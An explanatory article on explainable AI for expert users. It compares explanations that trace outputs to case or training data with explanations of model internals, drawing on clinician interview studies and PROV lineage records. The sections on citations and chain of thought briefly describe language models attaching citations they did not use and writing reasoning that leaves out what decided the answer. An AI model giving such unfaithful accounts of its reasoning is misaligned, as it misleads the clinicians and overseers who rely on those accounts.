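# Explaining AI outputs to expert users: sources and data, or the workings of the model

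## What is the difference between explaining where an output came from and explaining how the model works?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable. It began with expert systems, programs that reasoned from handwritten rules. It grew quickly in the late 2010s, when neural networks, which have no such rules to read, became widely used. Its audience now includes doctors, pilots, engineers and lawyers who must decide whether to act on a computer's output.

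Explanations for expert users come in two broad kinds, which expose different mistakes. A *provenance explanation* traces an output to the case data, documents or training data behind it. An *internals explanation* describes how the model computed the output from its inputs. For a computer-generated diagnosis, a doctor might get a provenance explanation that lists the blood tests behind it, with dates and laboratories, or an internals explanation that charts how strongly each test counted for or against the diagnosis.

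### Expert users

An *expert user* is someone trained in the field where an AI system is used, though usually not in AI, who is responsible for the decision. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes domain experts similarly, as people who know their own field deeply, have little or no expertise in machine learning, and mainly want to know whether to trust an output and whether it fits what they already know.

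Developers and end users need different explanations. A data scientist can use an explanation that exposes a bad decision rule, because she can fix the rule. An end user, according to *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025), mainly needs something to check the decision against, and how the model works is less important. The same divide exists outside medicine, in weather forecasting. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), developers may want diagnostics that expose biases, while forecasters may want to test whether the relationships in the model make physical sense. Communities in a storm's path are unlikely to look at such material.

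Auditors usually review a decision after it has been made. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a payment-fraud system in which compliance officers want tamper-evident logs that let them reconstruct a blocked payment, while the analyst handling the payment wants help deciding quickly whether to override the block. Patients need an explanation they can follow and that does not frighten them, as *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) notes. These are all researchers' sketches of roles, which are weaker evidence than interviews with clinicians or analysts.

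The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, makes a similar distinction in its 2024 Concept Paper on machine learning. It separates the explanations that engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need from those that flight crews, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need while working.

Expert users also differ, mostly in how much time they have. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, contrast an operator who must suddenly take over from an automated vehicle with a doctor who reviews a computer's diagnosis. The operator has to know what the system was doing, where its limits lie and what to do next. Explaining its internal logic is unnecessary and might even slow the operator's reaction. The doctor, they argue, must understand why the model picked this diagnosis over the other possible ones. This is an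 engineering argument, not an experimental result, but it is a reason to doubt that one kind of explanation will suit every expert.

### Models and language models

In machine learning, a *model* is a mathematical function whose numerical settings, or *weights*, come from data. During *training*, an algorithm runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Nobody wrote down the rules that the resulting *trained model* follows, so its outputs need explaining.

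Most of today's leading models are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple connected units. A *language model* is a model trained to compute which words are likely to follow a given text. It produces answers, summaries or computer code by repeating that step.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI capabilities and risks, also distinguishes a model from a *system*, which combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface, filters or web access. This matters for provenance because the surrounding system normally keeps the record of where a laboratory value or a web page came from, while the model receives only a number or a string of text.

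### An invented alarm

Suppose that a hospital ward has an alarm that estimates each patient's risk of collapse over the next few hours and sounds when the score passes 0.5, and that one patient's score is 0.8.

The model behind it is a logistic regression, about the simplest kind there is. It adds up a contribution from each input to get a total, z, and then squeezes z into a number between 0 and 1:

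score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For this patient z is a baseline of −2.6, plus 1.5 for lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen), plus 2.0 for the number of infusion pumps running at the bedside, plus 0.5 for everything else. That makes 1.4, which gives a score of 0.80. The doctor could see either of two displays:

| Input | Provenance explanation | Internals explanation |
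|---|---|---|
| Lactate | High; blood drawn 14 hours ago | Adds 1.5 |
| Infusion pumps running | Three; read from the pumps 2 minutes ago | Adds 2.0 |
| Everything else | Routine readings from the past hour | Adds 0.5 |

The provenance column shows the first error. The lactate value is 14 hours old and the patient has had treatment since, so it is weak evidence of their current condition. If a fresh test had come back normal and lactate had added nothing, z would have dropped to −0.1 and the score to about 0.48, and the alarm would not have sounded.

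The second error is in the right-hand column. The pump count carries more weight than anything else, and a doctor on this ward would know why that is odd. Staff there rarely run three pumps at once unless they are giving noradrenaline, a drug that holds up the blood pressure of very sick patients. The count merely stands in for the drug, and doctors give the drug because they already know the patient is in danger. Take away those 2.0 points and the score is about 0.35. (A proper repair would mean training the model again without the pump count, which would shift the other weights too.)

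Each display hides the error that can be found in the other. The display of sources shows that the pump count is accurate, recent and straight from the device. The display of the model's workings shows a medically sensible contribution from lactate, but the figure of 1.5 doesn't show how old the blood sample is. Neither display flags an error. The doctor finds the errors because she knows how fast lactate changes and what three pumps usually mean.

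The two problems also need different fixes. She can order a new blood test on the spot to replace the old one. The pump problem affects every patient on the ward, and only the people who maintain the model can fix it.

The pump half of the story has a real counterpart. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* concludes that the model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology". According to the article, the model reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients, but only 63% when it used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% when it used data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

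In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) more cautiously list the antibiotics as one of three factors that may have contributed to the model's poor performance, along with how Epic defined sepsis cases and the model's limited ability to generalize to new hospitals. Epic released a revised version in 2022, but more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

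### Three things provenance can cover

*Case data* are the facts about the patient, aircraft or payment at hand. Their provenance is their *data lineage*, a record of each data item behind an output, with its origin, its time and the steps applied to it. *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) also includes how the data were collected and who changed them.

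The web-standards body W3C has a standard vocabulary for such records, called PROV, which describes the history of data in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the alarm case, the lactate result is an entity, drawing and analysing the blood are activities, and the nurse and the laboratory are agents.

*PRISMA* (2026), a proposal for managing pharmaceutical knowledge, also uses an older distinction by the computer scientists Buneman, Khanna and Tan. *Where-provenance* is the place a value came from, and *why-provenance* is the set of conditions that justify including it in the result. For the lactate value, the "where" is a row in the laboratory's database. The "why" might be a rule that accepts the latest result from the past 24 hours, and that rule is what would need to change.

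*Source documents* matter mainly with language models. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a system fetches documents and a language model answers from them, usually with citations. For example, a pharmacist who asks about a drug interaction gets an answer and a link to a guideline. *Citation correctness* means that the cited passage supports the claim, and *citation faithfulness* means that the model used the passage to produce the claim. A citation can be correct but not faithful if the model reached its answer without the passage and then attached it as a plausible source, which is called *post-rationalization*. The pharmacist can check correctness by reading the guideline, but she can't tell from the guideline whether the model used it.

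*Training data* are the examples used to set the model's weights. A coarse account of them can cover which hospitals and years the cases came from and who labelled them. *Training-data attribution* gives a much finer account by estimating which training examples shaped a given output.

The distinction between provenance and workings is less clear for training data, because the model's weights are learned from it. If the ward's doctors had been told that nearly all the training patients with three pumps were already in intensive care, they might have spotted the pump problem without examining the weights.

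### Three things that pass for the workings

Explaining how a model works takes more than exposing its internals. Sheh and Monteath (2018) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that anyone with access to a neural network can print out all its weights and intermediate values. The printout would be a complete and accurate account of the computation, but for any serious problem nobody could understand it.

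A model made of readable rules can still be hard to understand. A decision tree, which is a branching set of if-then rules, needs a great many small rules to learn the simple boundary y = x. A person learns about as much from those rules as from a neural network's weights. So in practice people offer a simpler explanation in place of the full computation.

One example is *feature attribution*, which scores how much each input contributed to an output. The 1.5 and 2.0 in the alarm case are feature attributions, and they are exact because that model only adds before converting the total to a score. Inputs to a neural network interact, so an attribution method has to divide the credit between them. Shapley values, for example, do this with a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. For images, the result is often a saliency map, a picture with the influential regions highlighted.

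*Mechanistic interpretability* means finding the parts of a neural network that carry out a given computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a rough example from image models, where early layers may detect edges and basic shapes and deeper layers combine them into faces or objects. A mechanistic finding would identify the particular units involved and show, for example, that switching them off changes the output.

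Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps are in plain language, so an expert can follow them without any training in AI. But the chain of thought is also text that the model generated, and it can leave out what determined the answer. A language model asked about the patient on the ward could write two sensible paragraphs about lactate and never mention the pumps, even if the pumps had determined its answer.

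### Source, depth and scope

Sheh and Monteath sort explanations along three dimensions that don't correspond to the division between where an output came from and how the model works. Their paper reappeared online in February 2026, but it dates from 2018 and describes the field as it was then.

Sheh and Monteath use *source* to mean where the information in an explanation came from, not a document. An introspective explanation comes from the process that made the decision, while a post-hoc rationalisation comes from somewhere else, such as a second program that monitors the first from outside. There is a continuum between the two, and Sheh and Monteath warn that an end user may be unable to tell which kind she has.

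*Depth* is how far back the explanation goes. An attribute explanation covers how the model used the inputs it was given. The simplest version only identifies which inputs mattered, as a saliency map does, while a fuller version also shows how they mattered. A model explanation, as Sheh and Monteath call it, goes back further, to how the model arose from training data and background knowledge.

*Scope* separates justification, which concerns a particular decision or group of decisions, from teaching, which concerns the model's behaviour more generally. "Why did this patient score 0.8?" asks for a justification. "How far would lactate have to fall before the alarm stopped?" asks for teaching. (Its contribution would have to drop from 1.5 to below 0.1.)

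One of Sheh and Monteath's examples is a service robot that has taken the long way around a building. When asked why, it answers, "Because Fred told me to go that way last week." This answer has the greater depth because it refers to past experience, yet they class it as a post-hoc rationalisation. An explanation can therefore identify the real origin of a decision without describing the process that made it. They think this is good enough for a surprised passer-by, but they want introspective explanations that go back to the training data for accident investigations and legal compliance.

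They found that explanations of that depth were "largely forgotten" in the research of the time. Their example is an autonomous military machine that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. It is useful to know which parts of the image caused the mistake, but knowing how training produced it may also show where else the machine will make it. Researchers have since done more on this. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) cites, for example, a 2021 paper by Ariful Islam Anik and Andrea Bunt on explaining training data to promote transparency, so the 2018 finding should not be taken to describe the field today.

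The scheme also leaves out the history of the inputs before they reach the model. An attribute explanation would cover the lactate value and a model explanation would cover the training patients, but neither would include the fact that the blood sample was 14 hours old.

### Appropriate reliance and overreliance

Any of these explanations can be judged by what the expert does next. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting an AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong output, and *underreliance* means rejecting a right one. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of civil aviation directors, EASA (2026) warned that operators may "over-trust or under-trust" what a system produces.

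A true explanation does not guarantee appropriate reliance. *Who Are You Explaining To?* cites earlier experiments in which explanations that did not suit the reader led to inappropriate reliance even though their evidence was technically correct. In *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations come about, Zhong (2026) similarly notes that displaying information about a model does not ensure that anyone understands it. Whether people understand the information has to be measured.

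Measuring reliance means counting both the false alarms a doctor acts on and the real ones she dismisses. Suppose the invented alarm sounds 100 times and is right 80 times. If she acts on every alarm, she makes 80 correct decisions and overrelies 20 times. An explanation then makes her warier, and she dismisses 10 of the false alarms but also 10 of the real ones. Her overreliance has halved, but she still makes 80 correct decisions because she now misses 10 patients who needed help.

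## What do expert users ask to have explained?

Evidence on what expert users want comes largely from interviews with doctors and nurses, often about a prototype or a tool they have never used on a patient. Few ask about a model's technical design. They more often ask whether the data fit their patients, whether trials or published research support the advice, and whether the result makes medical sense. But many also like one kind of explanation of the model's workings, a simple chart of which inputs raised or lowered a score.

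### Twenty brain-stimulation specialists

*Clinician perspectives on explainability in AI-driven closed-loop neurotechnology* (Schopp, Starke and Ienca, 2025) reports interviews with 20 clinicians in Germany and Switzerland (13 neurologists, five neurosurgeons and two psychiatrists). The interviews lasted 34 minutes on average. The clinicians work with closed-loop devices, which record brain signals and adjust their treatment in response. One example is adaptive deep brain stimulation, which treats disorders such as Parkinson's disease by delivering current through electrodes in the brain.

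| What the clinicians raised | Number out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Strongest concern is the output: its safety, benefit to patients and clinical relevance | 11 |
| Little value in technical details | 9 |
| Charts or summary statistics of the training data | 9 |
| Clear safety limits on what the device may do | 7 |
| Willing to use a model despite its opacity | 6 |
| Whether the training data represent the full range of symptoms | 4 |
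| Access to the raw input data | 3 |
| Formal explanation methods, such as feature importance, raised unprompted | 3 |
| Links to the publications behind a result | 1 |

Nine clinicians dismissed technical details such as the type of algorithm and the number of layers and parameters. Some pointed out that conventional deep brain stimulation works well even though nobody fully understands how. Two said that doctors often find the right settings for a device by trial and error.

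The questions about training data were more practical. Tremor varies widely among people with Parkinson's disease, and clinicians wanted to know whether the model had learned from patients like their own. One clinician suggested a chart of symptom clusters that would show which group a patient belonged to.

The three who wanted raw input data were research-minded clinicians who hoped to inspect the signals themselves. Raw data may not suit other clinicians. Schopp and colleagues note that doctors can readily interpret a blood pressure or a laboratory value but usually have no training in reading electrical recordings from the brain. Tracing an output back to such a recording gives most of them little they can check.

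The paper overstates its counts when it concludes that clinicians want to know what data a system uses and how its output serves their clinical goals, rather than how the algorithm works internally. It reports "broad agreement" on wanting summaries of the training data, but only nine of the 20 clinicians wanted them. The 17 who didn't mention formal explanation methods in a half-hour conversation may still care about them.

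The nine turned down details such as the number of layers in a network, which would not help anyone judge a particular output. A doctor can find such details useless and still want to know which inputs led to a recommendation. The paper reports that clinicians valued feature importance scores, and it recommends providing them.

The sample was narrow, too. Eighteen of the 20 clinicians were men, nine were professors, and all had published in the field. Few validated AI systems exist in this area of medicine, so the clinicians were mostly predicting what they would want.

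One clinician described a case that shows why the workings of a model can matter. The clinician had worked with a start-up on a model in which a hormone level was unexpectedly a significant predictor. The data scientist liked the result, but the clinician called it "complete nonsense" medically. The hormone was a proxy for a drug that only very sick patients receive.

This is the same kind of error as the pump count in the invented alarm, and a record of where the hormone measurement came from would not have exposed it.

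Schopp and colleagues warn that clinicians' preferences do not settle the question of accountability. An explanation may be good enough for a doctor's daily work but not for regulators, or for patients when a device acts on their brains. One interviewee said repeatedly that engineers need to understand the algorithm to validate the system and find its errors. Doctors who don't examine the workings themselves are relying on someone else to do it.

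### Whether the result makes clinical sense

In an earlier study, *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals*, Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) followed the design of a warning tool in a neurological intensive care unit in Zurich. For patients who had bled around the brain from a burst aneurysm, the tool estimated the risk over the next 48 hours of delayed cerebral ischemia, a dangerous loss of blood supply to the brain. The clinicians could see a display of the model's workings.

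The paper's total of 112 clinicians and developers combines 95 survey respondents, six focus group participants and 11 interviewees. Its findings about explanations come mainly from the interviews, some of which were with developers, so they rest on far fewer than 112 clinicians.

The developers had put two displays of Shapley values on the screen. A bar chart showed how facts known at admission, such as the severity of the bleed, affected the risk, and a heat map showed how each laboratory value's contribution changed over time. A senior doctor thought the bar chart made sense but said of the heat map, "I don't need to know all this, I am not a mathematician."

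The doctor's own questions were about the patient. The doctor asked what the staff had done on the day the risk was high, whether they had ordered a CT scan, whether the patient went on to develop the condition, and whether the risk would fall after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers the pressure inside the skull. Most of this was case history, which the hospital kept in a separate records system, so clinicians consulted that system alongside the tool. They also wanted to consider things the tool had no data on, such as a patient losing the ability to move an arm.

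The Shapley values still gave doctors something specific to question, although the display gave them no way to find the answer. A junior doctor noticed that a high white blood cell count was raising the score, knew of no link between those cells and the condition, and wondered whether it was a random correlation. A senior doctor had a similar doubt about creatinine, a marker of kidney function, but then wondered whether it might be a new biomarker for the condition.

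Bienefeld and colleagues conclude that the clinicians were looking for results that fitted established knowledge, while the developers hoped to discover new patterns. Comparing a result with established knowledge is a good way to catch a nonsensical predictor, but it can also lead a doctor to reject a surprising result that is correct. The paper cites a sepsis warning system whose alerts clinicians did not trust until patients showed symptoms. The alerts had to be delayed until then, which defeats much of the purpose of an early warning.

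Kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians were just as wary in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), which tracked what people did on the screen as well as what they said. Senior clinicians repeatedly hovered over the curves of the patient's data, treating the AI's output as a hypothesis to test. They trusted a ranking of important inputs only when it "conforms to medical logic", as one put it. To judge how urgent a case was, they needed to see how quickly the patient's measurements were changing as well as the risk score. These clinicians used both kinds of explanation, checking the model's workings against the case data.

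### Evidence that the advice is right

Qian Yang of Cornell University and her colleagues tried to build a tool based on how doctors settle disagreements about treatment. According to a 2023 press release on Newswise, they interviewed nine doctors and three clinical librarians. Doctors who disagreed would look up the relevant research and consider how good each study was and how closely it matched the patient.

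The team's prototype therefore showed relevant studies next to the AI's suggestion, with summaries written by the language model GPT-3. In interviews, doctors said they preferred this to an explanation of the AI's inner workings.

This does not clearly favor provenance, because the press release contrasts the prototype with earlier attempts both to explain the algorithm and to describe its training data. A study can also support a recommendation without having played any part in producing it. That may not matter to a doctor choosing a treatment, who mainly wants to know whether the advice is sound, but it would matter a great deal to an investigator asking why the AI gave that advice.

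Other clinicians have asked for research to back up a suggestion. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, showed mock alerts to 11 emergency and intensive care clinicians in Atlanta. Seven preferred a fuller alert with a link to the supporting study over a brief recommendation, and two wanted a brief alert with a link. However, the versions also differed in other ways, so the link may not explain the preference for the fuller alert.

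In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians handling complex cases wanted the AI to compare treatment plans using identifiable studies, relevant groups of patients or patterns in similar cases. Patterns in how other doctors treat such patients could be useful where no trial exists.

Clinicians also want evidence about the tool itself. Many doctors told Yang's team they wanted to know whether it had been through clinical trials, though such tools usually have not. A doctor in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of an AI tool for chest X-rays, asked about the tool's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). The doctor also asked what "gold standard" the testers had compared it with.

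In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez report that healthcare professionals consistently asked for explanations, but ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust. The researchers used 41 questionnaires and six interviews, and they caution that the sample came largely from one region of Spain and may have attracted people already interested in AI.

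Some clinicians would accept accuracy in place of an explanation. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed 23 UK clinicians about electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity). Most did not particularly want to understand how an algorithm reached its decision, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. One emergency doctor said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less."

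That is a big proviso, because most of these clinicians did not trust the automated readings they already had, which individual doctors called "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous". Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues also defined explainability very strictly, as a full understanding of every step the algorithm takes. The clinicians were happy with less, such as colours on the tracing to show what the algorithm had picked out. They also worried that with AI they might lose access to the original data once a computer had processed it, which suggests that they still wanted to be able to check.

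### Support for explaining the workings

Darla and colleagues also surveyed 57 acute-care clinicians, and 45 of them (79%) agreed that understanding increases trust. It isn't clear what kind of understanding they had in mind, because the paper's text refers to understanding how AI generates its outputs, but the table of results gives the statement as "Understanding AI outputs increases trust". A clinician could agree with the wording in the table while thinking only about what a risk score means. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, though only 22 had ever used AI in clinical practice.

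Clinicians sometimes ask for data lineage when they talk about transparency. A nurse in the Atlanta interviews said, "You never know who put the original information in", and thought people would trust the system more if they knew.

*Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) reports the same thing from a test of a mock-up with 16 members of an HIV care team in South Carolina. The screen numbered each patient's visits instead of dating them, and one participant could not tell when the measurements were taken. Another asked when an entry for injection drug use had been recorded. Staff don't collect such information at every visit, so an old entry can easily look current.

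There is firmer evidence for explaining the workings from Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, who asked people to compare actual explanations. They showed 15 German clinicians, 12 of them cardiologists, a model's estimate that a patient's heart failure was about to get worse. Each clinician saw three explanations of it:

- a bar chart of Shapley values for seven blood measurements
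- a table of changes to those measurements that would alter the prediction
- a short rule based on two of the measurements

Twelve of the 15 ranked the bar chart first. They liked its familiar format and how quickly they could read it, and ten said it matched their own clinical judgment.

This is good evidence that heart specialists like a simple chart of the model's workings. It doesn't show that they prefer workings to sources, because all three options explained the model, and none offered a dated list of test results or a link to a study. Some of the improvements the specialists suggested would have added more case data, such as how a measurement had changed over time.

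Researchers in Bangladesh also found support for explaining the model's workings. In *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), 14 clinicians each assessed three maternal health cases. In 30 of the 42 responses, they preferred an explanation that combined rules with Shapley values. All had less than five years of clinical experience, so more experienced clinicians might have answered differently.

The German and Zurich results are more consistent than they first appear. Haas and colleagues' bar chart showed seven familiar blood measurements at a single moment. The senior doctor in Zurich was content with a similar bar chart but objected to the heat map, which showed many more values changing over time. Clinicians may welcome an explanation of how a model works if they can read it quickly and it uses measurements they already know.

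### When clinicians want an explanation

Clinicians do not want an explanation for every output. One participant in the HIV study would look for one if the AI rated a patient as high risk and the participant's own estimate was lower, but probably wouldn't bother if the two agreed. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, and suggest that senior clinicians would turn to explanations mainly when an output was unexpected or offered a new insight.

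This habit is efficient, but it won't catch a mistake that the doctor and the AI share. A doctor who already thinks the patient in the hypothetical alarm is getting worse has no disagreement to resolve, so she would not open the explanation and find out that the lactate result was 14 hours old.

The difficulty of the decision matters too. Six of the 14 Australian clinicians mentioned complexity, and one contrasted assigning a patient to a bed with distinguishing pneumonia from another lung disease. For decisions covered by a guideline, the clinicians in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* mainly wanted the AI to confirm what they were doing.

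However, the hardest cases may also leave the least time for reading explanations. A doctor in the Zurich focus group wanted to see within minutes whether a high score made sense and whether to order an emergency scan.

It is less clear whether junior or senior staff need explanations more. Two participants interviewed by Rahman and colleagues raised clinicians' experience, and one of them, a senior nurse, said that junior staff need explanations most. But in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, the senior clinicians were the ones who kept probing the data. Neither study tested why, but juniors may need someone to spell out the reasoning, while seniors know which curve to check.

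### Other occupations

Developers ask about provenance as well. For *How to explain it to data scientists?*, Degen, Min and Nagaraja (2025) interviewed 12 people at Siemens who had built machine learning models. The interviews were about an imagined system that would choose, test and maintain models semi-automatically. Some interviewees wanted to know how balanced the training data were, whether any were synthetic, what rules governed their use and how the raw data had been processed. They also wanted performance measures and an explanation of how the system ranked its options.

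Mingels and Penders (2026) found a different contrast in interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians emphasized how to use an output and act on it, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. So expert users and developers don't divide into one group that wants provenance and another that wants workings. Both may ask about data, for example, but an expert user may want the date of one blood test where a developer wants a description of the whole dataset.

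Outside medicine, *SpheriCity* (2026) reports how sustainability experts judged a chatbot designed to support decisions in their field. They relied on visible citations and traceable evidence to decide whether its answers were credible. They valued answers that brought material together and helped them think through trade-offs more than a single definitive answer. The preference for citations may not carry over to risk scores, because a chatbot's written answer contains claims that a reader can look up and a risk score does not.

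The clinical findings may not carry over to pilots, air traffic controllers, weather forecasters or intelligence analysts either. A doctor planning a course of treatment may have time to read a study, but a controller separating two aircraft does not. This is a guess based on working conditions, and it doesn't show what controllers would ask for if they had the choice.

### Wanting an explanation and benefiting from it

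An explanation that people like may not help them decide well. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), 11 participants found the explanations meaningful and useful, and five said they were more willing to act on the AI's advice. A few people did not notice the explanations, and three complained of information overload.

Being more willing to act on advice helps only when the advice is right, so comparing experts' decisions with the correct answers in experiments is a better test than asking them what they like.

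Users can prefer an explanation that they don't fully understand. In interviews that Haas and colleagues held with 15 clinicians, the Shapley chart was the clear favourite, but seven clinicians were unsure about some part of it, such as what the values meant. Six misread the table of alternative scenarios as a series of measurements over time. Both groups had already received a short introduction to each explanation.

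Rahman and colleagues tested what happens when explanations conflict. They showed clinicians an alert with two sets of reasons from different explanation methods. In one case, one method's top reason matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and none of the other method's reasons did. The clinicians were not very concerned as long as the alert was right, and six said in the interviews that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

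Their attitude is reasonable if an alert only prompts them to examine the patient themselves. But every alert in the exercise was correct. After a false alarm, a clinician would need the reasons to be accurate to see what had gone wrong.

The riskiest requests are for advice on what to change. One clinician in the HIV study imagined a display that attributed part of a patient's risk to homelessness, so that a social worker could try to find the patient housing. Another said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, that would be the problem to fix first. The doctor in Zurich who asked about mannitol wanted to know what would happen to the patient after a treatment.

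Feature attributions do not answer such questions. Bienefeld and colleagues point out that their model had learned only correlations, so a change that lowered the score would not necessarily lower the patient's actual risk. Housing may well help someone keep up with HIV treatment, but the model's score is not evidence that it does.

In the invented example, switching off the three infusion pumps would lower the score enough to silence the alarm, but it would also stop the drug that was keeping the patient's blood pressure up.

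## How can an output be traced to case data and training data?

Several clinicians in the interviews wanted to know how old a measurement was or who had entered it. A system that keeps good records can show this, and tools for keeping such records have existed for years. Tracing an output to training data is harder. Developers can describe a dataset as a whole, but they can only estimate which examples shaped a particular output, and in recent tests the estimates often failed to identify the right examples.

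### A lineage for one risk score

The PROV vocabulary has terms for entities, activities and agents, and for the links between them. In W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), an activity such as a laboratory test *uses* one entity, the blood sample, and *generates* another, the result. The result is *derived* from the sample. An agent, which can be a person, an organization or a program, bears some responsibility for what happened.

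Suppose that the invented ward alarm checks a second patient at 14:00 and gives a score of 0.25, well below the 0.5 at which it sounds. Part of the lineage might look like this:

| Time | Activity | Agent | Entity generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13:10 | Draw blood | Ward nurse | Blood sample |
| 13:25 | Measure lactate | Laboratory | Lactate, 5.0 mmol/L |
| 13:31 | Convert units (divide by 9) | Data-import program | Lactate, 0.56 mmol/L |
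| 13:58 | Fill in missing breathing rate | Data-preparation program | Breathing rate, 16 a minute (ward median) |
| 14:00 | Compute score | Alarm software | Risk score, 0.25 |

Some laboratories report lactate in milligrams per decilitre, and dividing by about 9 converts that to millimoles per litre (mmol/L), the unit this model uses. This laboratory already used mmol/L, but the import program divided the value anyway and turned a worrying 5.0 into a normal 0.56.

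The mistake kept the alarm from going off. This patient has no infusion pumps running, so z is the baseline of −2.6 plus 1.5 from other readings. That gives a z of −1.1 and a score of 0.25. A lactate of 5.0 would have added another 1.5, raising z to 0.4 and the score to 0.60.

A doctor reading the table could catch the error, because the unit is the same before and after the conversion. She would also see that nobody had measured the patient's breathing rate, which she could do herself in a minute. Without the lineage, the breathing rate of 16 would have looked like a measurement.

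PROV helps here because it can treat each version of a value as a separate entity. In W3C's example, a car may be one entity in Boston and a different one after somebody drives it to Cambridge. If the hospital's system had kept only the latest lactate value, 0.56 would have overwritten 5.0 and nobody could have seen what went wrong.

The table would not show other errors. If the nurse had put this patient's label on another patient's blood, every row would still look normal. The table also would not show the alarm's odd reliance on infusion pumps. And since the alarm stayed silent, the doctor has little reason to open the record.

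Making the record tamper-proof would not solve these problems. *Non-repudiable provenance for clinical decision support systems* (2020) presents software for producing lineage records that nobody can later disown, and evaluates it on three uses of a clinical system. Such records would help an investigator who suspected tampering, but they would also preserve any wrong labels.

Lineage is also useful after someone has found an error. *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research* lists questions that a decision support system should be able to answer, including which decisions a particular rule or guideline affected. Similarly, once the doctor reported the faulty conversion, the hospital could search for every other score that depended on it.

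### Turning records into explanations

A full lineage record is usually too long to read while making a decision. Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, built a system that turns PROV records into short written answers. They worked with the UK's data protection regulator on the example of a fictional lender and its applicants. A model estimated each applicant's chance of failing to repay. The lender automatically rejected applications above 50% and approved those below 20%, and a simulated loan officer decided the rest.

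One applicant's estimated chance was 35%, so the case went to the officer. The record included a credit history dated 28 June 2019 and a credit score dated 30 June, both of which the model used on 3 July. It also showed that the officer rejected the application despite the automated recommendation to approve it. The record identified the officer and the documents the officer used, but not why the officer disagreed with the recommendation.

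The applicant could choose from a list of questions, such as whether the data were up to date. For each question, the software ran a query to find the relevant part of the record, then inserted the names and dates into a prewritten sentence. The team identified 13 kinds of question and could answer eight. The other five included questions about fairness and bias, which the team left out because experts don't agree on how to define those terms.

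The answers also left the model unexplained. The system could list the data that went into the model, but Huynh and colleagues call this only "syntactic usage", because an item may go into the model without affecting the result. W3C illustrates a similar point with a painter who mixes a color but never puts it on the canvas. In the alarm example, the lineage shows that the software received a breathing rate of 16, but finding out whether that number changed the score requires an explanation of the model's internals.

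Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, later estimated how much work such explanations take. For a simulated system that allocates school places, they produced 12 explanatory sentences in about two hours each. That is not much time, but the engineers were experienced members of the research team, and the estimate leaves out the work of building the underlying software and connecting it to a real system. Twelve staff from a credit agency and a school admissions team gave overwhelmingly positive feedback on the explanations' usefulness, but this doesn't show that the explanations would help anyone find a mistake.

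The engineers had to revise their work 13 times, in some cases because the record lacked data needed for a sentence. They could fill these gaps because they controlled the simulation, but a hospital that never logged when nurses drew blood cannot recover those times. Such gaps are a risk in medicine because decision support systems and third-party add-ons often lack the audit features of the main records system, according to *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System*.

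*Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018) describes the same approach outside medicine and finance, in a system for operators who assign tasks to vehicles. When something changes, such as an intelligence report, the system notifies the operator and can generate a short explanation of why it suggests reconsidering a vehicle's task.

### Getting from a summary to the original records

Many models receive summaries of a patient's history instead of individual events. Luo (2021), in *A Roadmap for Automating Lineage Tracing*, gives the example of a model that predicts whether a patient with asthma will need emergency or inpatient care for it in the next year. The model might predict a high risk partly because the patient had two asthma-related emergency visits in the past 12 months.

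In Luo's example, the patient's records list a viral infection as the main diagnosis at one visit and a collapse at the other. The software counted both as asthma-related because it includes any emergency visit with an asthma code, even if asthma was not the main diagnosis. A doctor who saw only the total of two might assume the patient had had two serious asthma attacks.

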